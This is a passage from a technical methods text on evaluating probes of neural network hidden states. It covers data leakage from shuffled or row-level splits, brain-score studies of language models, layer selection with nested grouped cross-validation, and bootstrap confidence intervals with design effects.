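Grouping by problem also leaves the same templates in both training and test data. All 500 problems come from 12 templates, about 42 problems each, so almost every template appears in every fold. The grouped result therefore rules out only memorised problems, although Goel and colleagues say it rules out memorised templates. Each template draws its numbers from a fixed list, so correct answers may follow patterns. If the right answers to one template are usually multiples of ten, a probe could learn to score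 an answer of 41 as likely wrong from the number alone.

They did test whether the probe depends on the type of error. The wrong answers are of five kinds, such as adding one to the right answer, multiplying it by ten or giving it in the wrong unit. When trained on four kinds and tested on the fifth, the probe had an AUROC above 0.91 in every case. Off-by-one errors were the hardest for most models, as expected, since 41 looks much like 40. So the probe cannot be relying on a separate sign for each kind of error, such as an extra zero. But it could still pass this test by relying on a sign common to all five, such as the answer being unusual for its template.

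Results at the earliest layer give some reason to suspect that the probe relies on surface clues. When Goel and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all tokens of the prompt, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0. At that layer, each token's embedding contains no information about the other tokens, so the words and digits alone separate most corrupted contexts from clean ones. This conflicts with their explanation that later tokens carry traces of the error. When the probe used only the last token, its AUROC at layer 0 was exactly 0.5, as expected if every prompt ends in the same token. That result therefore does not show that the signal at later layers comes from checking the arithmetic.

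Holding out one template at a time would test this directly and take only 12 rounds with `LeaveOneGroupOut`. The same rounds should include a classifier trained on the layer 0 averages. If the classifier's score fell towards 0.5 on new templates while the probe at the best layer stayed near 0.99, that would be much stronger evidence that the model represents the error itself.

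## Neighbouring moments: matching language model layers to brain recordings

Neighbouring moments in a recording resemble each other, as neighbouring places on a map do, and no column in the data marks where one group of moments ends. This problem matters most in studies that compare language models with the brain. A person reads or hears a text while a scanner or electrodes record brain activity, and the same text goes through a language model. Researchers take the hidden state at one layer for each moment and fit a regression that uses it to predict the activity at each recording site. The regression is a probe whose label is a brain signal. Its correlation or R² on held-out moments is the layer's *brain score*. Researchers rank layers by this score, and usually rank models by their best layer.

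The best-known study of this kind is *The neural architecture of language* by Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), which compared 43 models on three sets of recordings. In Pereira2018, ten people read 168 short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. In Fedorenko2016, five people with electrodes on the brain read 52 sentences word by word. In Blank2014, five people listened to eight stories in a scanner that took an image every two seconds. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned moments to training and test data at random. GPT2-XL, a network trained to predict the next word, had the highest brain score, and models that predicted words better also had higher brain scores. They took this as evidence that the brain also works by prediction.

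### Why a shuffled split leaks

Neuroscientists call a row-level split *shuffled*. A *contiguous* split holds out unbroken stretches of time, such as whole passages or stories.

Neighbouring moments are alike in both the brain recordings and the hidden states. Brain signals change slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A language model computes each hidden state from the current words and the words before them, so neighbouring states have overlapping inputs. With a context of 512 tokens and speech at three or four tokens a second, the hidden states for two successive scans in Blank2014 share about 98% of their input.

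Suppose that a brain region ignores the text altogether and its signal merely drifts, so that each scan has a correlation of 0.8 with the next and of 0.8ᵏ with the scan *k* places later. The figure is realistic. The Blank2014 data contain only fluctuations between 0.008 and 0.09 Hz, and filtering pure noise to that band gives successive scans a correlation of about 0.78. If both neighbours of a test scan are in the training data, the best linear guess from the two explains

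R² = 2 · 0.8² / (1 + 0.8²) = 0.78

of the variance. In a contiguous block, only scans near the edges have close relatives in training. The R² is about 0.64 for the first scan inside the edge, 0.41 for the second and 0.01 for the tenth. The table gives the averages.

| Split | R² from drift alone |
|---|---|
| Five random folds | 0.75 |
| Contiguous blocks of 100 scans | 0.04 |
| The same blocks, with ten training scans dropped on each side | below 0.001 |

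These are upper limits. A regression on hidden states approaches them only if the hidden states show which moments are close together, and overlapping text makes that likely.

### A predictor with no language in it

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, tested how far time alone could go on the same three datasets. Their predictor, OASM (orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model), takes two steps to build:

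1. Give every row a column of its own, with a 1 in that column and 0 in all the others.
2. Blur the 1s with a bell curve over neighbouring rows of the same passage, sentence or story.

In an experiment with 384 sentences, the second sentence of a four-sentence passage has a large value in its own column, smaller values in the columns of the other three sentences, and zeros in the remaining 380. Inputs are therefore similar within a passage and perpendicular between passages. If a whole passage is in the test set, its columns contain only zeros in the training data, so the regression can learn nothing about that passage and OASM, by construction, has no predictive power under a contiguous split.

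With shuffled splits, OASM scored higher than GPT2-XL in both experiments that make up Pereira2018. On Blank2014, its R² was 103.6 times that of GPT2-XL. Since R² cannot exceed 1, GPT2-XL must have explained less than 1% of the variance there.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, repeated the comparison with three ways of combining a sentence's tokens into one vector. GPT2-XL never did significantly better than OASM under shuffled splits. The table shows the share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that OASM also explained, and how well the curve of scores across GPT2-XL's 48 layers matched between the two splits. The ranges cover the three ways of combining tokens.

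| Dataset | Share also explained by OASM (shuffled) | Correlation between the two layer curves |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | over 80% | −0.86 to −0.60 |
| Fedorenko2016 | over 50% | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Blank2014 | nearly 100% | −0.65 to 0.46 |

On Pereira2018, early and late layers scored best with shuffled splits, while middle layers scored best with contiguous ones. The layer that looked "most brain-like" with shuffled splits was therefore one of the worst with contiguous splits. Shuffling distorted the results less on Fedorenko2016, probably because electrode signals change faster than the blood flow that fMRI measures.

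Despite OASM's success, the shared variance could still be related to language. Sentences in the same passage share a topic and are also close in time, and Hadidi and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the two effects with these recordings.

### What remains under contiguous splits

GPT2-XL's scores fell under contiguous splits but stayed above zero. Feghhi and colleagues then looked for the simplest inputs that could match those scores. The table gives R² for the two Pereira2018 experiments with whole passages held out. Each row from the third onwards adds inputs to those in the row above, and the researchers kept the combination of inputs that worked best.

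| Input to the regression | 96 passages | 72 passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 0.0315 | 0.0371 |
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 0.0134 | 0.0314 |
| Adding one fixed vector per word | 0.0248 | 0.0395 |
| Adding word senses and syntax | 0.0268 | 0.0425 |
| Adding GPT2-XL | 0.0319 | 0.0449 |

Adding GPT2-XL to the other predictors raised R² by 0.005 in the first experiment and 0.002 in the second. These gains slightly understate the network's contribution, because the syntax vectors came from GPT2-XL's hidden states. Still, length, position and fixed word vectors together had a higher R² than GPT2-XL in the second experiment and about four-fifths of its R² in the first.

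Sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 98% to 100% of the variance explained by an untrained GPT2-XL. A simpler explanation for the good scores of untrained networks is that the sum of a sentence's token vectors depends on how many tokens there are, and that the position vectors, though random, are the same for every passage and so still encode position. Schrimpf and colleagues had taken these scores as a sign that the transformer architecture itself resembles the brain.

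Hadidi and colleagues extended the test to 45 models. Among models that use context, next-word prediction performance no longer correlated significantly with brain scores when the splits were contiguous and each model used its best way of combining tokens. In every dataset, position and word count (plus fixed word vectors for Pereira2018) accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-XL explained. Adding GPT2-XL to these simple inputs significantly improved predictions for 3.4% of the sites in Pereira2018, 4.7% of the electrodes in Fedorenko2016 and none of the regions in Blank2014.

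However, controlling for position may remove part of the language signal that the comparison is meant to detect. In Fedorenko2016, activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence, and the original study linked this rise to the reader building up the sentence's meaning.

### Replies from researchers who use brain scores

The neuroscientist Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, called the preprint of the later paper "unequivocally correct" about shuffled splits, but feared that readers would dismiss all work of this kind. Nastase checked papers from several other groups and found that they had used contiguous splits or separate test stories. Nastase also called the three datasets odd because they are small, two consist of isolated sentences or short passages, and the analyses cover only regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. Other researchers had found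 the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in much larger samples, including one with about 100 people in the scanner.

The published paper bears out much of this. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of other recordings and found only one with shuffled splits. They limit their conclusions to the three datasets and describe the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive. Of the eight studies they identified with shuffled splits, only one had clearly said so. (Nastase also caught a smaller leak in the preprint, which standardised the inputs before splitting the data. The published version uses the training rows alone.)

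Schrimpf has since adopted stricter splits. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), on which Schrimpf is a senior author, held out whole topics of Pereira2018, each covering several passages. This halved the raw scores of trained models compared with a random split of sentences. The scores of untrained models fell even more, to about half those of trained models. Hadidi and colleagues hold out passages but deliberately keep other passages on the same topics in training, so their scores apply to new passages on familiar topics, not to new topics.

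AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the untrained models' scores to the way transformers combine information across tokens. In their own experiments, position vectors and attention mattered most, which fits the simpler explanation based on position equally well. Deciding between the two explanations would require subtracting what position and length predict.

Comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design avoids part of this dispute, since both have access to length and position. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on either English children's stories or computer code. The study scored them with cross-validation folds that kept each passage, story or sentence context together. The table gives the mean correlation over all twelve layers.

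| Recordings | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018, 243 sentences | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

On Pereira2018, training on English raised the brain score by 0.053 compared with training on code (95% interval 0.046 to 0.060). Brain scores can therefore reflect something that a network learns from English, even on one of the disputed datasets. Fedorenko2016 showed no such gain, although its scores were the highest in the table.

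### Cutting one long story into blocks

Holding out whole stories is impossible if every participant heard only one. *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025), which presents a software library for such analyses, used brain recordings for a single 56-minute story and for chapters from *The Little Prince*. Shuffled folds gave substantially higher scores than contiguous folds on both datasets. Dropping the scans next to each boundary between contiguous folds lowered scores further.

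How many scans to drop depends partly on the regression's input. The blood response arrives several seconds after the words, so analysts usually include the hidden states of *k* earlier scans:

H(t) = [h(t), h(t−1), …, h(t−k)]

With *k* = 4, successive rows share four of their five hidden states. Dropping at least *k* scans at every cut removes this overlap. In tests by Binhuraib and colleagues, predictions on the *Little Prince* recordings improved until the earlier scans covered about 9 to 12 seconds, or roughly five or six scans, so the gap should be at least that wide. Slow brain signals may require a wider gap. The language model's context also crosses the cut unless the analyst restarts it there, a precaution Nastase mentions.

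A baseline that uses only time can show whether the gap between training and test moments is wide enough. Binhuraib and colleagues provide one in which the similarity of moments *i* and *j* is exp(−|i − j| / ℓ), where ℓ sets how slowly similarity fades with distance in time. If this baseline still scores well under the chosen folds, closeness in time is still leaking information from the training data to the test data.

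Another control shifts the hidden states along the recording and moves those pushed off the end to the beginning. The shifted states stay smooth over time but no longer line up with the words. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied this and several other controls to three sets of recordings, and none of the 414 comparisons passed them all. But only 35 had a positive correlation before the controls, so this is a weak test of models that do predict brain activity. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) reports that some configurations did pass its matched controls.

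### Photographs shown in blocks

Temporal leakage is worst when the label changes as slowly as the signal. Spampinato and colleagues (2017) recorded EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp, while people looked at photographs of 40 kinds of object. A neural network identified the kind of object from the EEG with about 83% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. But the researchers had shown the photographs in blocks, one kind of object per block, and every test recording came from a block that also supplied many training recordings. Each block was therefore a group with a single label, the case in which the additive model of group and label predicts inflated scores.

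Li and colleagues examined this result in *Training on the test set?* (2018), an early version of a critique they published in 2020. Accuracy fell to chance when no block contributed to both training and test data. Such a test needs more than one block of each kind of object, so that every class appears in training. The high accuracy also disappeared when pictures of different kinds followed one another in rapid succession.

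Their most telling experiment gave all recordings in a block the same arbitrary label, unrelated to the pictures, and classification accuracy was still nearly perfect. This is the check for group memory proposed earlier, and it shows that a classifier can identify the block from the EEG without using information about the pictures. Leaving slow electrical drift in the signal made the problem worse.

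A reply, *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), defends blocks as a way to get a clearer signal. It argues that the correlations last seconds, not minutes, and that Li and colleagues used a design that exaggerated them. In its own version of the arbitrary-label experiment, accuracy rose by less than 10%, compared with about 50% for Li and colleagues.

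The drift may well differ in size between laboratories, but correlations lasting a few seconds are enough to connect neighbouring pictures in a rapid sequence, and a random split puts those neighbours in both the training and test sets. A small inflation in one laboratory's recordings also does not explain why accuracy fell to chance when whole blocks were held out. Experimenters could keep the clearer signal and avoid the leak by showing each kind of object in several blocks, in a different order each time, and testing on blocks absent from training.

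### Splitting by person or by record

Medical datasets often contain many recordings of each person, taken over days or weeks. Researchers call a split *subject-wise* if it keeps all of a person's recordings on the same side and *record-wise* if it assigns each recording separately. Saeb and colleagues recommended the subject-wise split for classifiers that will diagnose new patients.

Little, who had reviewed that paper, replied in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (2017) that a subject-wise split changes how researchers measure a classifier but does not remove confounds from the data. If all the patients in a study used one model of phone and all the healthy people used another, a classifier could score well on a subject-wise test by detecting the phone.

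The exchange also raised the possibility that a subject-wise split underestimates performance. Suppose a probe predicts from phone data whether someone is having a good or a bad day. There are ten equally common types of people, who show it in different ways. The probe is always right about a type it has trained on and guesses otherwise. If a study recruits one person of each type, the final probe, trained on all ten, will be right about everyone. But leaving out one person removes the only example of that type, so the subject-wise score is 50%. The record-wise score is close to 100%, which matches the final probe's accuracy on new people.

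The underestimate is much smaller if the ten people are a random sample, because some types appear twice and others are missing. With *m* people in the training set, the expected accuracy on a new person is 1 − 0.9ᵐ / 2.

| What is measured | People in training | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Finished probe on new people | 10 | 83% |
| Leaving out one person at a time | 9 | 81% |
| Five folds split by person | 8 | 78% |
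| Folds split by record | 10 | about 100% |

The subject-wise scores are now two to four points too low, and the record-wise score is 17 points too high. The subject-wise split is therefore better for claims about new people, unless a study deliberately recruited one person of each type. Plotting accuracy against the number of people in the training set would show whether the remaining underestimate matters.

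A record-wise split suits a device that its owner has already calibrated, but the model should be trained on earlier days and tested on later ones. A 2026 review, *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, describes two studies that pooled everyone's days and split them at random, and one that held out whole participants. Another study trained a separate model for each participant and tested it by ten-fold cross-validation. Each model was therefore free of other people's data, but if the folds were random, the training data included the day before or after most test days.

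## Choosing a layer without using the test folds

The brain studies usually rank models by their best layer, which inflates the scores if the layer is chosen using the same test rows that produce those scores. Grouped folds don't prevent this, because the inflation comes from choosing among layers, not from how the rows are split.

### The best of thirty equal layers

Suppose a network has 30 layers and a probe's true accuracy is 75% at every one of them. With 300 independent test rows, each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.75 · 0.25 / 300), or 2.5 points. Some layers will score above 75% by luck and others below, and the best layer is by definition one of the lucky ones. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 30 is on average 2.04 standard errors too high:

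expected best = 75 + 2.04 · 2.5 = 80.1%

In real networks, errors are correlated across layers. All the probes are scored on the same test rows, and neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so a row that is hard at one layer tends to be hard at the next. Chance error shared by all layers raises or lowers every score equally, so it can't make one layer look better than another. If the errors of every pair of layers have correlation *r*, the excess is √(1 − r) times what it would be with independent errors.

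| Correlation between layers | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1% |
| 0.5 | 78.6% |
| 0.9 | 76.6% |
| 0.99 | 75.5% |

The number of layers matters less than the size of the test set. Going from 30 independent layers to 60 raises the factor only from 2.04 to 2.32, while cutting the test set to a quarter of its size doubles the excess. With grouped data, a score from 300 rows covering 30 questions can have a much larger standard error than one from 300 rows covering 300 questions, and a larger standard error means a larger excess.

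Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much choosing a layer by its test score raises the reported score in networks that process EEG recordings. They probed six networks, each with trained and with random weights, on three datasets, for a total of 36 combinations. In each one, they compared the highest test score of any layer with the test score of the layer that did best on separate validation data. The difference was 0.034 on average and 0.191 at most. In 9 of the 36 combinations, the intermediate layer chosen by test score beat the output layer, but the one chosen by validation score scored more than 0.01 below the output layer.

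The difference that Jeon and colleagues measured cannot be negative, since no layer scores above the highest one. It also includes any loss in score from choosing a poor layer on the validation data. One dataset had only four people in its test set, and a layer that worked well for the validation people may not have worked well for those four.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found a much smaller effect. They probed 16 language models for facts about the spelling of words, with folds grouped by word, and chose the layer for each test fold by its score on the other folds. The highest score of any layer was only 0.001 to 0.019 above the score from this method, depending on the task. They compared just 12 layers per model and had 800 examples per task, with at least 405 different words. Their method needs no extra probes if it reuses the scores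 from ordinary cross-validation. But the probes scored on the other folds were then trained on data that included the test fold, so that fold still has some influence on the choice of layer.

### Nested grouped cross-validation

Nested cross-validation separates the choice from the score completely. Take 100 questions with ten answers each, 30 layers and five possible strengths for the penalty on large weights, which gives 150 combinations of layer and penalty. The guide by Baygin and colleagues leads to the following order of operations:

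1. Divide the questions into five outer folds of 20 before computing anything from the hidden states.
2. Set one outer fold aside, and divide the other 80 questions into four inner folds of 20.
3. For each of the 150 combinations, train a probe on three inner folds and score it on the fourth, until each inner fold has served once for scoring. Each time, fit the scaling and any PCA (a method that compresses the hidden states to fewer dimensions) on the 60 training questions only, and apply them unchanged to the other 20.
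4. Choose the combination with the best average inner score. Settle ties by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the earlier layer.
5. Refit the scaling, the PCA and the probe on all 80 questions with the chosen combination.
6. Predict the outer fold once.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the other four outer folds, and compute the reported score from the outer predictions alone.

This requires training 5 · (4 · 150 + 1) = 3,005 probes, which is usually practical for linear probes because the network has to process each answer only once. The inner score of the winning combination tends to overestimate its performance because it is the highest of 150 scores, the same bias that affects the score of the best of 30 layers.

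Different outer folds may choose different layers, so the nested score measures the whole procedure of searching and fitting, not a single layer. This is another reason to average the AUROC over the outer folds instead of pooling the predictions. Anyone who wants a single probe can rerun the selection on all 100 questions, and the nested score remains the estimate of how well that probe will do.

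The inner folds also need to be grouped by question. If only the outer folds keep each question's answers together, the final score is still fair for new questions, but the inner scores favour layers where the probe can recognise a question, so the procedure may pick a layer that does poorly on new ones. Baygin and colleagues warn against this combination. It is easy to produce by accident in scikit-learn because `GridSearchCV`, like the scoring function, splits by row by default for classifiers.

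*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used this combination, with `GroupKFold` outside and `StratifiedKFold` inside, to check whether selection had inflated its AUROC. The nested score was 0.905 for Qwen2-7B and 0.788 for GPT-2-Large, against 0.910 and 0.761 with ordinary cross-validation, and the paper concludes that there was no inflation. However, it used the inner folds only to choose how many dimensions to compress the hidden states to, and the ordinary scores always used eight. The comparison therefore can't show how much choosing a layer would inflate the AUROC.

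### How much leaks through preprocessing

The damage from fitting a preprocessing step on all rows depends on the step. Baygin and colleagues constructed an example with 240 rows to illustrate the mechanism, using four batches of recordings that differ in both their average values and their mix of classes. Accuracy is 88.3% with scaling fitted on all rows and 82.5% with scaling fitted on the training rows. The effect should be far smaller in a typical probing dataset. Leaving out a random tenth of 240 rows typically moves a column's mean by about 2% of its standard deviation, though leaving out whole groups can move it further.

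Steps that use the labels do much more harm. Another constructed example has 60 rows with random labels and 10,000 columns of noise. Keeping the columns that best match the labels and then cross-validating gives an accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 51.7% when the columns are chosen again inside each training set. Picking the most predictive neurons before making the folds can inflate a probe's accuracy in the same way.

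### How stable the chosen layer is

Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *ALL THE FACTS, STILL THE WRONG ANSWER*, list the layer chosen in every outer fold. They gave vision-language models a set of cards describing items, as an image or as text. The model had to pick three items that together met limits on cost, weight and compatibility. A probe on the last prompt token predicted whether the model's answer would be valid. Each condition had 400 tasks with one row each, so the folds needed no grouping. Dai and colleagues used five outer and four inner folds and ran the procedure on five random divisions of the tasks, which gives 25 choices of layer per condition. The table shows five of the conditions, with the AUROC averaged over the five divisions.

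| Model and input | Cards | Most frequent choice | Range of choices | Nested AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, text | 4 | layer 27 (15 of 25) | 23–41 | 0.875 |
| Gemma-3-12B, text | 6 | layers 22 and 26 (4 each) | 2–31 | 0.609 |
| Gemma-3-12B, text | 8 | layer 7 (4 of 25) | 5–48 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, image | 4 | layer 28 (8 of 25) | 21–29 | 0.744 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text | 8 | layer 23 (18 of 25) | 3–24 | 0.576 |

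For Gemma-3-12B, the choice of layer was stable when the probe worked well. With four cards, 21 of the 25 choices were layer 26 or 27. With eight cards, the choices were scattered over almost the whole network because hardly any layer had a signal detectable in the inner folds, so it would make no sense to name a best layer for eight cards.

A stable choice doesn't require a strong signal. In the last row, layer 23 won 18 times out of 25 with an AUROC of only 0.576. The choices agree partly because the training data overlap. Any two outer training sets in one division share three quarters of their rows, and all five divisions use the same 400 tasks. If layer 23 did well on these tasks by chance, it would keep winning, and detecting that would require new tasks.

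Nested scores can also fall below chance when there is no signal to detect. For Gemma-3-12B with images of eight cards, one division gave an AUROC of 0.451. The highest of 49 test scores would almost never be that low.

An unstable choice is harmless if the layers are about equally good. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) predicted whether Qwen3-4B would solve each of 444 programming tasks from its hidden state before it wrote any code. Di Cicco used inner folds to choose the layer and the penalty together in each of 50 random splits. The chosen layer was 30 in 16 splits, 29 in 13 and 33 in 8. In a separate comparison, the cross-validated AUROC was between 0.873 and 0.878 at all eight candidate layers, so the choice made little difference. The nested AUROC was 0.881. Layer 29 was the earliest layer that Di Cicco recorded,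 so an earlier one might have done slightly better.

### A probe that has to work on other data

Nested cross-validation is a way to choose a layer that works on new rows from the same dataset, but Yen wanted to use the NQ-Swap probe on claims that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote when it broke biographies into single statements. Yen had altered a year in each biography and told the model to correct mistakes. A matched control compares 108 claims in which the model restored the original year with 62 in which it copied the altered one.

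Yen tried two rules for choosing the layer. One takes the layer with the highest held-out accuracy on NQ-Swap, and the other compares the variance between the two classes with the variance within each class. With the row-level split, both chose layer 20, where the AUROC on the matched control was 0.63, compared with 0.98 at layer 28.

Pair leakage had made the held-out accuracies unreliable, but choosing a layer by held-out accuracy still fails when the pairs are grouped. Over 20 grouped splits, accuracy on NQ-Swap averaged 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28, so this rule would still lead to layer 20 rather than layer 28. The probe does best on NQ-Swap at a different layer from the one where it transfers best. Choosing layer 28 for its test score of 0.98 would mean using the test to select among the 21 layers that Yen compared.

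To judge whether 0.98 is impressive, Yen scored the same claims with random weights instead of the trained ones. At layer 28, 95% of these random directions had an AUROC between 0.09 and 0.91 on the matched control. Hidden states usually vary much more along a few directions than along the rest. If the two kinds of claim differ along one of those few, most random directions capture some of that difference. The sign is random, so the AUROC can be far above or far below 0.5. Yen considers this explanation plausible but did not test it.

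The comparison gives each layer a p-value, which is roughly the share of 2,000 random directions with an AUROC at least as far from 0.5 as the probe's. With 21 layers, about one would fall below 0.05 by luck even if the probe were no better than a random direction. The *Holm correction* allows for this:

1. Sort the 21 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by 21, the next by 20, and so on down to 1. If a result is smaller than the one before it, raise it to match.
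3. Count a layer as significant only if its corrected value is below 0.05.

Yen also applied the test to a second contrast, between claims that contradict the biography and claims faithful to it. For this contrast, the correction raised layer 18's p-value from 0.046 to 0.93. Only layer 28 remained significant after correction, and only for two of the three ways Yen drew the random directions. The table gives layer 28's corrected p-values.

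| Random directions | Contradicting or faithful claims | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| All directions equally likely | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Drawn to vary like the NQ-Swap hidden states | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Drawn to vary like the claims' hidden states | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Directions of the last kind tend to point along the ways the claims differ most, so more of them separate the two classes well. On the matched control, about 13 of the 2,000 did at least as well as the probe. This is the hardest of the three tests and the most relevant, because the main worry is that the probe has picked up a prominent difference between the claims that has nothing to do with conflict. The evidence for layer 28 is therefore weak, despite an AUROC of 0.98.

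With 21 layers, such a test also needs at least 420 random draws before any corrected p-value can fall below 0.05. Yen's other comparison used only 100 probes trained on shuffled labels, so no layer could have passed it.

Random directions' scores vary less on some datasets. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which separates test prompts from ordinary conversations, random directions scored close to 0.5 at every layer of six models, so the spread has to be measured for each dataset.

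If the trained probe's layer is selected from several, random directions should go through the same selection. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) ran random directions through its full procedure, which picks the best of 17 layers on validation data. Their average AUROC was 0.71, above the chance level of 0.5, while the trained probe reached 0.95. Using separate validation data does not remove this advantage, because a random direction that happens to separate the classes in the validation rows tends to separate them in the test rows too.

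### When the layer curve is enough

A curve of every layer's score is enough if the claim is about the curve's shape, for example that a property becomes readable early and stays readable. All layers should use the same grouped folds, so that an easy test fold raises the whole curve and not just one layer. Nesting is also unnecessary if the researcher fixed the layer in advance or has a separate dataset for the final score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose its layer by cross-validation on the training data, keeping pairs together, and then scored the probe on other datasets.

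The curve can also show the most that choosing a layer could have added to the score. In one test in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), the AUROC was between 0.885 and 0.934 at every layer after the embeddings in all four models, so the best layer was at most 0.049 above any other. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) points out that its three best layers differ by less than 0.015, but this limits only the effect of choosing among those three.

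*Knowing When Not to Answer* relies on a correction for 49 layers to support its weakest main result, an AUROC of 0.686. The p-value of about 2 · 10⁻¹³ is far below the corrected threshold of 0.001. If the rows are independent, this is good evidence that the signal exists. But 0.686 may still somewhat overestimate its strength.

A nested score is necessary when the result is the best layer's score. This includes any comparison with a baseline that has no layers to choose from, such as a classifier that uses only text length, and comparisons between networks of different depth. If errors are independent, the best score among 12 equally good layers is on average 1.6 standard errors too high, and the best among 48 is 2.2 too high, so selection alone favors the deeper network. Nesting matters most when the signal is weak or there are few groups, because the bias can then be as large as the effect.

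Jeon and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve alongside the score of the layer chosen on validation data. Showing that the layer at the peak is better than its neighbours also requires a confidence interval for the difference between their scores.

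## Bootstrap confidence intervals for probe accuracy

A probe's accuracy is estimated from a limited sample of rows, and another sample would give a somewhat different figure. A 95% *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. The method used to calculate it should produce ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, and the share that actually contain it is the method's *coverage*. The interval is usually too narrow if the calculation treats related rows as independent or ignores that cross-validation reuses the same rows for training and testing across folds.

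### Resampling rows or whole groups

The *bootstrap* estimates how much a score varies by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data. For out-of-fold predictions, the *percentile bootstrap* works as follows:

1. Run the cross-validation once, and save the label, prediction, fold and group of each of the *n* rows.
2. Draw *n* rows at random with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all.
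3. Compute the score on this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores as the ends of the interval.

*World Models in Words* (Bourigault, 2026) uses this procedure to evaluate vision-language models. One measure is the share of correct answers that come with a physically impossible explanation, and both its numerator and denominator change between resamples. For AUROC, the analyst should again score each fold of the resample separately and average the results.

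The *cluster bootstrap* changes only step 2. With *G* groups, it draws *G* whole groups with replacement, and a group drawn twice contributes all its rows twice. If the groups differ in size, the number of rows varies between resamples and large groups have more influence on the score. Averaging within each group first would give every group equal weight, but this estimates a slightly different quantity. The interval should therefore use the same weighting as the score it accompanies.

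A paper should state which unit it resampled, as Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) do in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*. They studied how deep in a network one can still correct an answer about a degraded photograph by restoring hidden states from the clean one. They drew 1,000 bootstrap resamples of whole images and noted that the intervals apply only to the seven architectures tested. When they had asked about an image several times with the answer options reordered, they first reduced the answers to one majority result so that the repetitions did not count as extra evidence.

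A rough calculation can show whether a published interval is plausible. Bourigault reports that all intervals in the main tables are within ±2.5 points, but lists only 194 examples per condition for GPT-4o, which answered 63% correctly. Resampling 194 examples would give an interval of about ±6.8 points, and getting to ±2.5 would take about 1,400 examples. The reported intervals may be too narrow because the resampling treated several outputs for the same example as independent.

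The number of resamples affects only the precision of the interval's endpoints. With 1,000 resamples, each endpoint can be off by up to about 10% of its distance from the score. With 10,000, this falls to about 3%. More resamples cannot make up for having few rows or groups.

### The design effect

Suppose a probe for the printed numbers in Shalankin's street images is right on 99% of the 4,200 versions. If all versions were independent, the standard error would be √(0.99 · 0.01 / 4,200), or 0.15 points, and the 95% interval would be about ±0.30 points. But each image supplies six versions, and if the probe is wrong on one version of a street, it may also be wrong on the others.

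The *design effect* measures how much this increases the variance of the score. For groups of *m* rows it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where ρ is now the correlation between the results (right or wrong) of two rows in the same group. The interval widens by the square root of the design effect.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent rows | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,200 | ±0.30 |
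| 0.2 | 2 | 2,100 | ±0.43 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1,200 | ±0.56 |
| 1 | 6 | 700 | ±0.74 |

In the last row, the probe is either right on all six versions of an image or wrong on all six, so the effective sample size is only 700. Shalankin reports using 1,000 bootstrap resamples for 95% intervals, but does not say whether versions or images were resampled. The results tables list accuracies without intervals, so readers cannot infer the resampling unit from the interval widths.

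In larger groups, a much smaller correlation has the same effect. Each city supplies 300 versions, so a correlation of 0.01 within cities gives a design effect of 4 and doubles the interval to ±0.60. For a claim about new images from the same 14 cities, the analyst should resample images within each city, which keeps the mix of cities fixed and leaves out this extra width. For a claim about new cities, the analyst should include it by resampling whole cities, using predictions for each city from probes that were not trained on it.

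In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) grouped the problems of MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, by subject and difficulty and found a correlation of 0.40 within these groups. Drawing whole groups at random made the scores vary almost three times as much. But when every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, the extra variation disappeared, and intervals that treated problems as independent were wide enough.

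Adding rows to existing groups has limited benefit. As *m* grows, the value of a group approaches that of 1/ρ independent rows. If ρ is 1/3, for example, ten answers to one question are worth 2.5 independent rows, and a thousand are worth less than three. Adding new questions would narrow the interval much more.

For plain accuracy, a formula can replace the cluster bootstrap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors* for language model benchmarks:

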